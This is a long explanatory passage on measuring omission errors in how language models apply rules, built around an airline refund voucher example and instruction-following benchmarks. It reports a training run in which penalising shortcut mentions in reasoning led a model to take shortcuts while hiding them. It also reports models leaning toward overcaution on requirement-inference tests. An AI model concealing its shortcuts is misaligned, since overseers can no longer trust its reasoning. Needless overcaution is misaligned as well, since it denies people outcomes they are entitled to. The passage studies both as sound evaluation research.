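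Human memory is only a loose guide to how language models behave in this test. A person has to remember a target that has disappeared from the screen, whereas the whole case and everything the model has written normally stay in its input. Cain and Mitroff's method of removing a found target also has no useful equivalent across separate conversations, because removing the late claim just produces the voucher-only version of the case, and nothing carries over from the conversation that included the claim.

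A log of an agent's look-ups is the nearest thing to eye-tracking. An agent that opens the claim record, sees day 45 and never opens the voucher register has stopped early. One that opens the register but doesn't report the voucher has made a different error, like a radiologist who looks at a tumour without recognising it. The log also shows what the agent opened first, which the order of its final answer may not show.

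### How many cases the test needs

A handful of cases can't reliably show a fall from 90% to 80%. For two independent groups of cases, the usual approximation for the number in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 7.84 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%. A power of 80% means that if the fall is really this large, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

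n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

The evaluator therefore needs about 196 voucher-only cases and 196 with both breaches. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, requires about 682 cases per group. Rates near 50% are also more variable, so detecting a fall from 58% to 48%, about the size of the one in the forest experiment, requires about 387 per group. Hollingworth and colleagues could use only 60 people because each person saw many photographs and the analysis compared each person with themselves.

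Pairing also helps with models. If both versions come from the same scenario, the number of cases needed depends on how often their results differ. Suppose that in 12% of scenarios the model names the voucher when it is the sole breach but not when the claim is also late, and that the reverse happens in 2%. The difference is again 10 points, but about 108 scenarios are enough, which means 216 cases instead of 392. The saving disappears if the two versions of a scenario are no more alike in difficulty than cases picked at random.

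The scenarios have to be different stories. Running 14 stories 14 times each also gives 196 answers, but if the voucher is especially hard to notice in one story, the model may miss it in all 14 runs. Repeated runs make the estimate for each story more precise, but they don't show how the model would do on other stories.

### How models search images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do search tasks much like those in the psychology experiments. In June 2026, Wick (*Do vision-language models search like humans*, 2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a set of 300 images, each with one to four black Ts among black Ls, and asked them to count the Ts in each image. If finding one T made a model miss others, it would count too few. Claude gave the exact number in 96.7% of images and GPT-5.5 in 99.3%, with no significant tendency to undercount. On the most crowded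 images, GPT-5.5 averaged more than 1,000 reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer.

This is the opposite of what research on human search predicts, but the task was an easy test. All the Ts were identical, and people miss the fewest second targets when the targets are identical. The question "how many" also prompts the model to keep looking. Wick collected no human results for the same images. The paper's summary describes the models as accurate above four targets, but no image contained more than four.

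Wick also used reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of search time. In one task, the models looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Each added letter slows people more when the target is absent, because they have to check more of the letters before they can say no. In the human data Wick used for comparison, each letter added 25.7 milliseconds when the target was absent and 9.2 when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern, using 2.9 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Claude's figures were 0.07 and 0.90, but it typically used only about five tokens per image, so these figures are weak evidence of how it searched.

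GPT-5.5 may be saying "no" without a full check, which would be a problem in a model that approves refunds. Wick suggests another reading, that the model spends its extra tokens confirming and locating a target it has found. Either way, the pattern isn't general. When the target was a black T among black Ls, so that colour didn't help, GPT-5.5 spent more extra tokens per letter with the target absent (12.5) than with it present (3.8), the same order as in humans.

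Smaller models do stop early. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma4-E4B search for small details in large images when they can zoom in on any area. GPT-6.1 sorted their failures by cause, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 96% of them. Giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75.1% of Qwen's failures and 85.4% of Gemma's.

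Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for correct answers, did not fix this. The rewards also favoured solving a problem in fewer steps, which may have encouraged early stopping. The team then changed the training so that after a wrong answer, the model had to zoom in on the image again before answering again. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 50.0% with ordinary training to 66.0% for Qwen, and from 27.4% to 40.6% for Gemma.

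These models stopped before they had found the target, which is closer to premature closure than to satisfaction of search. Wick's counting task involves several targets, but it never pairs a faint target with an obvious one. It would test satisfaction of search directly if every image contained one faint T and half of the images also contained a large, bold T. The same design works for program code. A model could be asked to report every bug in a function with a missing permission check, once with no other bug and once with an obvious crash a few lines earlier.

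## Measuring how omissions grow with the number of conditions

The refund rule has five conditions, but a real policy can have fifty. A longer rule can cause more errors because the model has more chances to miss something, and because each condition may become harder to handle when there are many others. The second effect is called load, and an evaluator can measure it only after subtracting the first.

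### Errors to expect without load

If a model handles each condition correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it handles all n conditions with probability q^n.

| Conditions | q = 0.98 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |

In each column, the model has the same accuracy on every condition, regardless of how many conditions there are. A fall from 82% at ten conditions to 36% at fifty is therefore not evidence of load.

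Long rules also make small differences between models easier to detect. By the formula used earlier for missed vouchers, it takes about 2,300 cases per group to distinguish a model that handles a single condition 98% of the time from one that does so 99% of the time. With fifty conditions, the same two models handle every condition in 36% and 61% of cases, so about 64 cases per group are enough. This method requires the model to judge every condition, and it assumes that errors are independent.

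To find out whether load matters, the evaluator measures q at each rule length. If q is lower with fifty conditions than with five, each condition has become harder to apply. If the share of error-free cases is higher than q^n, the errors are clustered. For example, a model that makes 20 errors in 100 cases of ten conditions each will have about 82 error-free cases if the errors fall at random, but 98 if they all fall in two cases.

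If the share of cases with no omissions is below q^n, where q is the average rate at which the model applies a condition and n is the number of conditions, some conditions are usually much harder than others. For example, a model that always skips the last of ten conditions but applies the other nine has a q of 0.9. The formula predicts that 35% of cases will have no omissions, but every case has one. Multiplying the individual rates for each condition gives the correct share, zero.

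Averaging accuracy over models before calculating the curve underestimates the share of faultless cases. If one model handles 98% of conditions correctly and another 78%, the average is 88%, which predicts 28% faultless cases at ten conditions. The true average for the two models is 45%. The evaluator should therefore calculate the curve for each model separately.

### Changing only the number of conditions

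Adding conditions to a rule usually changes other things too. The prompt gets longer, the new conditions may be easier than the old ones, and the tested condition may move to a different place in the prompt. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, describes a test in which the mix of easier and harder rules changed with the length of the list. Every prompt contained the same five demanding rules for an essay, such as an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, and the remaining rules named words to include or avoid. The five made up half of a list of 10 rules but only 3% of a list of 160, so average accuracy per rule would have overstated how well the models followed long lists.

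Suppose the airline's policy has grown to fifty conditions joined by "and", and the evaluator wants to know how often a model misses the voucher. Three versions of the rule separate the effect of length from the effect of number:

| Version | Conditions | Neutral sentences | Position of the voucher condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 0 | 3rd of 5 sentences |
| Padded | 5 | 45 | 25th of 50 sentences |
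| Full | 50 | 0 | 25th of 50 sentences |

The neutral sentences, such as "Seat maps are available on our website," are as long as the conditions they replace but require nothing. If the model misses the voucher more often with the padded rule than with the short one, the cause is the longer text or the new position. If it misses the voucher even more often with the full rule, that further increase comes from the number of conditions. The passenger's story is the same for every rule and contains the facts for all fifty conditions, of which she fails only the one about the voucher. Each version also needs a twin in which she declines the voucher, in case the model refuses more claims of any kind as the rule grows.

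To keep difficulty equal, the evaluator can first test each condition on its own, drop any that the model often gets wrong, and choose the five at random from the rest. The voucher condition will still be third of five in the padded rule and 25th of fifty in the full one, even though it occupies the same place in the text. Repeating the test with the voucher condition first and then last shows whether this difference matters. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews one experiment in which GPT-4 favoured words early in a list and LLaMA3-8b favoured late ones, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model.

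Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Wang and Sun that kept the length of the text fixed. Models read a stream of changing values for several keys and had to give the last value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys but less than 5% of the time with 46. So, at least for that model, the number of things to track can greatly affect accuracy even when the length of the text doesn't change.

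### Testing the product rule

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested how well the product rule predicts real results. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, has 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. Each task has one to ten instructions on things like length, formatting and punctuation. The task stays the same as the number of instructions grows, and a program checks whether each instruction was followed.

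The team predicted how often six models would follow every instruction by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. The prediction's accuracy depended on how they measured those rates.

| Individual success rates measured | Average error, 5 instructions | Average error, 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With each instruction alone | 21 points | 34 points |
| With the other instructions present | 4 points | 2 points |

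The product rule worked well once the rates accounted for the number of instructions, so the failures were close to independent. But rates measured on single instructions gave poor predictions, because the models followed each instruction less often when there were others. An evaluator who tests five refund conditions one at a time and multiplies the results could therefore greatly overestimate how often a model applies all five together.

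A second benchmark from the same team, on Python code, shows how compliance can fall because of which instructions are added rather than how many. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines under a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other instructions was to include the MIT License notice, which may have produced long lines. If so, that instruction caused the fall, and adding four different instructions would have done little harm.

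The grading method can also hide the effect of adding instructions. With ten instructions, 21.3% of answers followed all of them according to the checking program, compared with 65.7% according to GPT-4o as the judge.

### From 500 required words to 5,000

A company's policy manual usually contains many more than ten instructions. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025). It asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. They tested 20 models, with five runs at each list length. The best model included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while others declined steadily or fell sharply on shorter lists.

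The team counted a missing word as an omission and a changed form, such as "accountable" for "accountability", as a modification. Omissions far outnumbered modifications on long lists. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout made almost 35 omissions for every modification. Models also missed words in the last third of the list more often than words in the first third, especially on lists of 150 to 200 words. On lists of more than 300, they missed words throughout and the difference shrank.

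Some of these omissions may be due more to the reports being short than to models forgetting instructions. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about one word in three had to come from the list.

These results are now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 re-run by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize first repeated the original test on three older models and got similar curves. The newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000.

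| Model | Result | What went wrong on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, with one dip at 4,000 | Some unfinished reports with an apology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good up to 5,000 | Used up its output on reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of the words at 5,000 | Missed words; a safety filter also blocked some requests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nearly half of the words missing at 2,000 | Missed words from about 750 onwards |

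Arize has released its code and data, but no paper seems to have confirmed the result yet. The company treats word inclusion as a proxy that doesn't prove models follow every kind of instruction in a long list.

Eliav's July 2026 study is a reason for caution. It covers five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and counts how often an essay follows every rule. The table compares those results with the product rule's predictions, which are calculated from the result at ten rules.

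| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, observed | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, predicted | – | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, observed | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, predicted | – | 84% | 71% | 51% |

Both models did far worse than predicted on long lists, even though the added rules were the easier kind. One possible explanation is the number of rules itself. Another is that the rules became harder to satisfy together, because an essay with a fixed word range had to fit more and more required words. Some of Gemini's answers also contained leaked reasoning and no essay.

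The two studies are compatible. Arize scored each word separately, and a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 of them. Even with 80 words, a model that includes each one 99% of the time will include them all only 45% of the time. Arize also tested mostly larger models on a single type of instruction.

### Why a required word is easier than a condition

A model told to include the word "revenue" only needs to copy it from the instruction. To apply the voucher condition, it has to find the relevant fact in the passenger's story, recognise that "they gave me 50 euros towards my next trip" describes a voucher, and combine that judgement with the others. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into interpreting the rule, judging each condition from the evidence, combining the judgements and justifying the decision.

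A missing word is also easier to detect than a skipped condition, because anyone can search the report for the word, and the model can do the same before it finishes.

The word task is harder in one respect, though, because all 5,000 words have to fit into one coherent report, while a model can judge fifty conditions one at a time without them interfering with each other. A limit on the number of words is therefore not a reliable upper bound on the number of conditions.

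### Constraints that share one text

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested a wider range of instructions. The benchmark gives 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. For example, a model might have to write about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs without using the letter "e". Programs made all 369,753 constraint checks. The table gives averages over prompts of all lengths. Its last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which a model satisfied all of them less than half the time.

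| Model | Individual constraints met | All constraints met | Below 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 constraints |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 constraints |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 constraints |

GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words in Arize's test but failed more than half of these prompts once they had seven constraints. The kind of instruction evidently matters more than the number of instructions. In Vasileva's benchmark, models included the required words in 80% of checks but wrote the right number of paragraphs in only 40%.

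Load also made each constraint harder. Averaged over all the models, the success rate per constraint was well described by:

success rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Here k is the number of constraints. The formula gives 72% for a single constraint and 41% for each constraint when there are eight. Vasileva checked that the longer prompts did not contain harder types of constraint. The order of the constraints made almost no difference.

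Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints (0 means that two failures are unrelated, and 1 means that they always occur together). The exceptions were failures with a shared cause, such as a wrong number of sentences, which broke every constraint that depended on the sentence count. In a refund case, misreading the flight date could similarly cause errors about both the claim deadline and the delay. In a related image test, described in the conference abstract, Vasileva found a correlation of 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene tended to fail many constraints together.

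Across 15 models, 5.7% of answers met all eight constraints. The product rule predicts only 0.08%, given the average rate of 41% per constraint. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging strong and weak models. Refusals and answers that run out of space also add to it, because they fail every constraint at once.

When Vasileva raised the limit on output length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second. An evaluator who tests fifty refund conditions with a limit that suits five could similarly blame the number of conditions for answers that ran out of space. Asking models to plan before writing did not raise the number of constraints they could handle.

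### Separating three kinds of error

A model that fails under load has not necessarily forgotten a rule. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), a November follow-up to the work above, uses a task simple enough to distinguish forgetting from other causes. The model receives a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, and must copy a text of random words while making the replacements. Kutomanov varied five things separately: the length of the text, the position of a word in the answer, the share of words to replace, the number of rules, and each rule's place in the list.

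A program then aligned the answer with the correct text, word by word, and sorted the errors into three kinds:

- the model lost its place and skipped or repeated part of the text;
- it kept its place but applied a rule wrongly or not at all;
- it changed a word that no rule covered, which Kutomanov calls a misfire.

The distinction changed the interpretation of the first study, which had compared answers with the correct text line by line. At most 16% of the failures it recorded for GPT-4o mini were wrong replacements in the right place. Most of the others occurred because the model lost its place or the old method could not match the lines. Counting all the failures as missed rules would have greatly overstated how often the model ignored an instruction. In refund cases, the equivalent of a misfire is applying a requirement to a passenger it doesn't cover.

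Kutomanov tested seven small and mid-sized models and estimated how many rules each could be given before it applied a rule correctly only half the time. The estimates ranged from 10 rules for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. Newer models were not always better, since Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite reached only about 15. An airline would need to stop adding rules long before these limits, because a model that fails half the time is performing very poorly.

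As the number of rules grew, five of the models applied each rule less accurately, while the other two hardly changed within the range tested. All seven did worse on rules further down the list. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was one of the two that hardly changed, so its low limit probably comes from the position of the rules, not their number. A test that only added rules to the end of a list would not have separated the effects of position and number.

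### Load in current models

Models released in 2026 can keep track of many more simple instructions than those of 2025. The best of them also seem to lose little accuracy when there are more instructions elsewhere in a document. *LIFT* (2026) kept the number of constraints in each section fixed and increased the number in the rest of the document. At each step, performance fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and almost nothing for Kimi K3. Adding baggage rules to a manual may therefore have little effect on how accurately a leading model applies the refund rule.

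Large falls still occur when many demanding instructions apply to the same piece of text, as in the tests by Eliav and Vasileva. Refund conditions don't compete like this, so those falls may overstate the problem for rule application. But none of these studies adds conditions to a stated rule while holding their difficulty, the text length and the position of the tested condition fixed. The size of load's effect on rule application in current models is therefore unknown.

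There is better evidence that ordinary errors accumulate. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 insurance claims with an average of 23 rules each. Each request contained the claim file and a single rule, so the other rules could not add load. The best accuracy per rule was 95.5%, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9% of claims. If the same model achieved both figures, its 36.9% is close to the 35% that the product rule predicts (0.955^23).

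The benchmark's figures for human experts look quite different. The experts applied 94% of individual rules correctly and got every rule right in 92% of claims. If both figures covered the same judgements, the experts would have got about four-fifths of the rules wrong in claims that contained an error. That is hard to believe, so the two figures probably cover different sets of judgements.

Asking about each condition in a separate request means the model doesn't have to process a long rule all at once, but errors still add up across conditions. With 23 conditions and independent errors, a model has to get each condition right about 99.8% of the time to handle 95% of claims without a mistake.

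## Telling a missed condition from one the model knew but did not use

A model that approves a refund for a passenger who accepted a voucher may have overlooked the voucher condition. Or it may have registered the voucher, and even written about it, but decided as if the passenger had declined it. Only the first is an omission error, and the second needs a different remedy.

### Discussed or not, used or not

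An answer may or may not discuss a condition, and the condition may or may not affect the decision. For the passenger who accepted the 50-euro voucher, the four combinations look like this:

| Voucher discussed | Voucher affects the decision | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuses because she accepted a voucher, and approves the same claim if she declined it |
| Yes | No | Writes "I have checked for vouchers" and approves the claim either way |
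| No | Yes | Writes only "You are not eligible for a refund", but approves the same claim if she declined the voucher |
| No | No | Approves the claim either way and never mentions vouchers |

A grader who counts mentions would fault the model that refuses without giving a reason, although its decision is correct.

When a condition has no effect, the model may have omitted it, or may have misjudged the voucher in reasoning that its answer leaves out. The table describes only what an evaluator can observe, so finding the cause takes further tests.

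### Three tests

The evaluator tests whether the voucher affects the decision by changing only that fact, using the paired cases described earlier, and comparing the decisions over several runs. The effect can be partial. A model that refuses in 14 of 20 runs when she accepted the voucher, and in none when she declined it, uses the condition, but unreliably, which leaves six wrong approvals to explain.

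To help explain these omissions, the evaluator can give the model the same story with only condition 5 and ask whether that condition is met. In a separate request, the evaluator can give the model the full policy and ask it to restate every condition a passenger must satisfy.

| Restates condition 5 | Judges condition 5 correctly on its own | Likely cause of the wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model loses the condition when it reads the full policy |
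| Yes | No | The model misjudges what counts as accepting a voucher |
| Yes | Yes | The model can apply the condition but did not do so here |

Each request needs a separate conversation. Asking about vouchers before the decision would act as a reminder, and asking afterwards might lead the model to defend the answer it has just given.

If the model passes both tests, the cause is still uncertain. A question about one condition directs the model to the relevant fact, so a correct answer shows only that the model can judge the condition with that help. When it decided the claim, it may have skipped the condition, or judged it correctly and then left that judgement out of the decision. If the rule is in the prompt, the model can also restate it by copying. A harder test is to ask for an example of a passenger whom each condition would exclude.

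### Four legal steps and one verdict

Discussing every condition doesn't guarantee better decisions. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. The Court decides these cases in four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
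2. Was the interference lawful, meaning that it had a basis in the country's law?
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

If there was an interference, the state has to pass all of the last three steps, and failing any of them is a violation.

For each case, the model received the Court's summary of the facts and national law, about 5,000 words on average. It wrote an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. The team compared three prompts. One gave no guidance on the steps, another contained an expert's description of them, and the third contained steps the model had extracted from the Court's official guide.

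Three senior law students assessed answers to 22 cases, 20 for each prompt. They marked which steps each answer contained and rated how thoroughly it covered them compared with the Court's own judgment. Three language models, acting as automatic judges, did the same.

| | No guidance | Expert's steps | Steps from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps present, according to the students | 96% | almost 100% | 99% |
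| Steps present, according to the model judges | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Thoroughness, students' average out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

Lawfulness was the step most often missing. Without guidance, it was absent from about 10% of answers according to the students and about 18% according to the model judges. With the expert's steps, the students' figure fell to about 2%, but accuracy did not rise. Someone who always predicted a violation would also have been right 77% of the time.

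Coverage improved partly because the expert's prompt told the model to write four titled paragraphs, one for each step. An answer that followed this format would almost certainly mention all four steps, but a paragraph on lawfulness doesn't show that lawfulness affected the prediction.

One case shows the difference. A Turkish prison had withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family sent him. With the expert's steps in its prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Its instructions were to predict a violation and stop if the interference had no basis in domestic law, but it went on to the next steps. It had discussed the condition without committing to a conclusion or acting on one. (The Court accepted that the measure was lawful and found it proportionate.)

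### What 22 cases can show

With 22 cases, 82% is 18 correct predictions and 77% is 17, so the accuracies differ by one case. The 95% confidence interval for 17 of 22 runs from about 55% to 92%. With so few cases, listing the steps could still make predictions considerably better or worse.

Even fixing every skipped step might not have changed the score. Only a few answers left out lawfulness, and that omission can change a prediction only if the case depends on lawfulness. Raina and colleagues also found that the model tended to predict violations, so it could skip the lawfulness step and still be right about a state that broke its own law. A better test would pair cases that the state loses only because the interference was unlawful with versions in which the interference was lawful.

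Step 4 of the expert's prompt, as printed in the paper, also reverses the rule by telling the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it wasn't. If GPT-5.4 had followed this literally, it would probably have got most of the cases that reached step 4 wrong. Either the mistake is only in the printed version, or GPT-5.4 applied the correct rule from its training. Asking it to restate the rule might have shown which.

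The omission rate is also uncertain because the students disagreed about which steps were missing. Their 10% is six of 60 ratings, because three students each rated 20 answers. They gave the same label about 97% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every step is present. The paper's averages and agreement figures together imply that whenever one student marked a step as missing, at least one of the others did not. One unguided answer on the Turkish case combined lawfulness and legitimate aim in a very short analysis, and readers can reasonably differ on whether such a passage contains both steps.

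The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 usually goes through the four steps without being told to, and that a model can cover a step without using it. It is weak evidence for any particular omission rate.

### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

The students graded only the final answers, so a step missing from an answer may have been in the model's hidden reasoning. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, compared with about 1,300 for the answer. OpenAI doesn't release this reasoning, and the summary it can provide was empty for half of the unguided answers.

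Reading a model's full reasoning might not reveal whether it missed a condition or knew it but did not use it, because training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

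Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that included a penalty on reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

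Something similar could happen with refunds. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever it mentions a voucher in its reasoning but still approves the claim. The model might learn to stop mentioning vouchers but keep approving the claims. The company would then see fewer mistakes in the reasoning and more apparent omissions, even though the decisions hadn't changed. Evaluators using written reasoning as evidence should therefore check whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote there.

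### Requirements that the prompt leaves unstated

Experiments with unstated requirements are another way to separate what a model knows from what it uses. In the car-wash question, nearly any model can say that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed, but many still recommend walking there. In March 2026, Li and colleagues tested six open models on the question, and all of them got it wrong. They replaced one part of the question at a time and measured how much each model's preference for walking changed. Replacing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as replacing the goal of washing the car.

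They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The correct answer is always to drive, but every model preferred walking for short trips and switched to driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. The pattern was similar for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible. This experiment is the change-one-fact test repeated with many values. It showed that the models' answers depended heavily on the distance, which should not have mattered, and only slightly on the destination, which should have.

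The same team gave 14 models a benchmark of 500 such problems and counted a problem as solved only if all ten attempts were correct. Average accuracy was 59.2% when the requirement was implied and 74.5% with a small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car". The team takes this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it unprompted. That is plausible, but the reported hint scores are all multiples of 1/37, so they probably come from only 37 problems, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

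A follow-up paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), tests 14 models on four versions of 100 scenarios. The original version implies the requirement. Of the other three, one removes the requirement, one adds a sentence stating it, and one adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

| Accuracy | Implied | Removed | Stated | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
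| Average of 14 models | 83% | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 60% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 79% | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69% | 87% | 86% | 63% |

GPT-OSS-120B often failed to apply an implied requirement but usually applied a stated one, which is consistent with being able to use the requirement but failing to identify it. Claude Opus 4.6 did well when the requirement was implied, but it often gave the same answer after the requirement was removed. Some of its correct answers may therefore reflect a general tendency toward caution more than use of the requirement. Seven of the models leaned toward overcaution by more than ten percentage points, and two leaned the other way by as much. Prompts that told models to list the preconditions first made overcaution much worse, which matters for checklists.

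The irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy, so the sentence stating the requirement can't have helped just by drawing attention to that part of the prompt. But stating the requirement does more than remind the model of it, because the model no longer has to work it out. The refund rule already states its conditions, so we can learn little from these results about how often a model would skip one.

### Clues that the question does not point to

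People concentrating on one task can miss something in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through a ball game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *MixRea*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent in 21 language models, using 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each story contains a clue that the question does not mention, and the correct option must fit both the question and the clue.

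The wrong options fail in different ways, so a model's choice gives some indication of its error. These are the shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, worked out from its published scores:

| The option's answer to the question | The option's fit with the clue | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Fits | 67.9% |
| Right | Contradicts it | 14.1% |
| Right | Unrelated to it | 9.4% |
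| Wrong | Fits | 8.6% |

Cai and colleagues count the unrelated option as a sign that the model ignored the clue. Models chose it in 9.4% to 20.3% of cases. Gemini chose the contradictory option more often, but this doesn't establish that misjudging the clue was a bigger problem than missing it. A model that missed the clue could pick either option, because both answer the question correctly. A model could also detect the clue and still pick the unrelated option by mistake.

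The team read the models' explanations and concluded that the main problem was that the models focused too narrowly on the question. Asking the models about the clue on its own would have been a better check, because explanations can leave out or invent reasons. The results are also dated, since the test included models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may miss fewer clues.

### Looking inside the model

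Researchers who can see a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can search them for a condition that the answer doesn't mention. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from those numbers.

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to distinguish scenarios that implied a requirement from those that did not. The probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But their readings correlated only weakly with how strongly each model preferred the correct answer (0.125 and 0.224, respectively). The researchers conclude that both models represent the requirement but do not reliably use it.

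The probes may simply have detected differences in wording between the two versions. If the experiment used pairs from the team's earlier benchmark, there were many such differences to detect, because very few of those pairs were minimal edits.

The team also copied activations from the prompt that stated the requirement into the prompt that only implied it. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the average preference for the correct answer from odds of about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. It had little effect when the requirement did not apply, so the copied activations did not simply push the model towards one answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed almost nothing.

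Copying shows that information from a prompt that states the requirement can change Qwen's decision, but not that Qwen had the same information when the requirement was only implied. The failure with GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret, because the team changed only one layer at one position, and changing more might have worked. Neither model was among the seven that over-applied requirements. The claim in the paper's title is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about two fairly small models, but the evidence doesn't establish it for language models in general.

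In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) applied internal measurements to omissions that occurred naturally. They studied eight open models in conversations where a user states requirements for something like a hotel over several turns. The model has to turn these requirements into a database query, so a program can detect any that are missing.

Dokme and Heck used a probe to estimate whether the model represented each missing requirement as active just before writing the query. They then supplied the name of the missing field, such as "price range", and checked whether the model favoured the user's current value or a different one. They sorted the omissions by these two measurements. In a separate test, they added only the field name to the query and let the model fill in the value. The last two columns show the share of omissions that this repaired.

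| Group | What the measurements show | Omissions, Qwen-7B | Repaired, Qwen-7B | Repaired, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Requirement not active | 230 | 48% | 13% |
| Binding | Active, but the model favours a wrong value | 38 | 13% | 4% |
| Deployment | Active, and the model does not favour a wrong value | 197 | 93% | 49% |
| Ambiguous | No clear result | 222 | 55% | 13% |

The deployment group comes closest to a condition that the model knew but did not use. It made up 29% of Qwen's omissions, and adding the field name alone repaired nearly all of them. Across all four groups, the field name repaired about 61% of Qwen's omissions, so in most cases Qwen could find the right value once it was given the field. Llama needed more help than the field name alone.

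The groups do not prove that the omissions have separate causes inside the model. The deployment group excludes cases where the model favoured a wrong value after seeing the field name, but the structure group can include them. Since the repair also supplies the field name, part of the gap between 93% and 48% follows from how Dokme and Heck defined the groups. About a third of Qwen's omissions do not clearly fit any of the three explanations.

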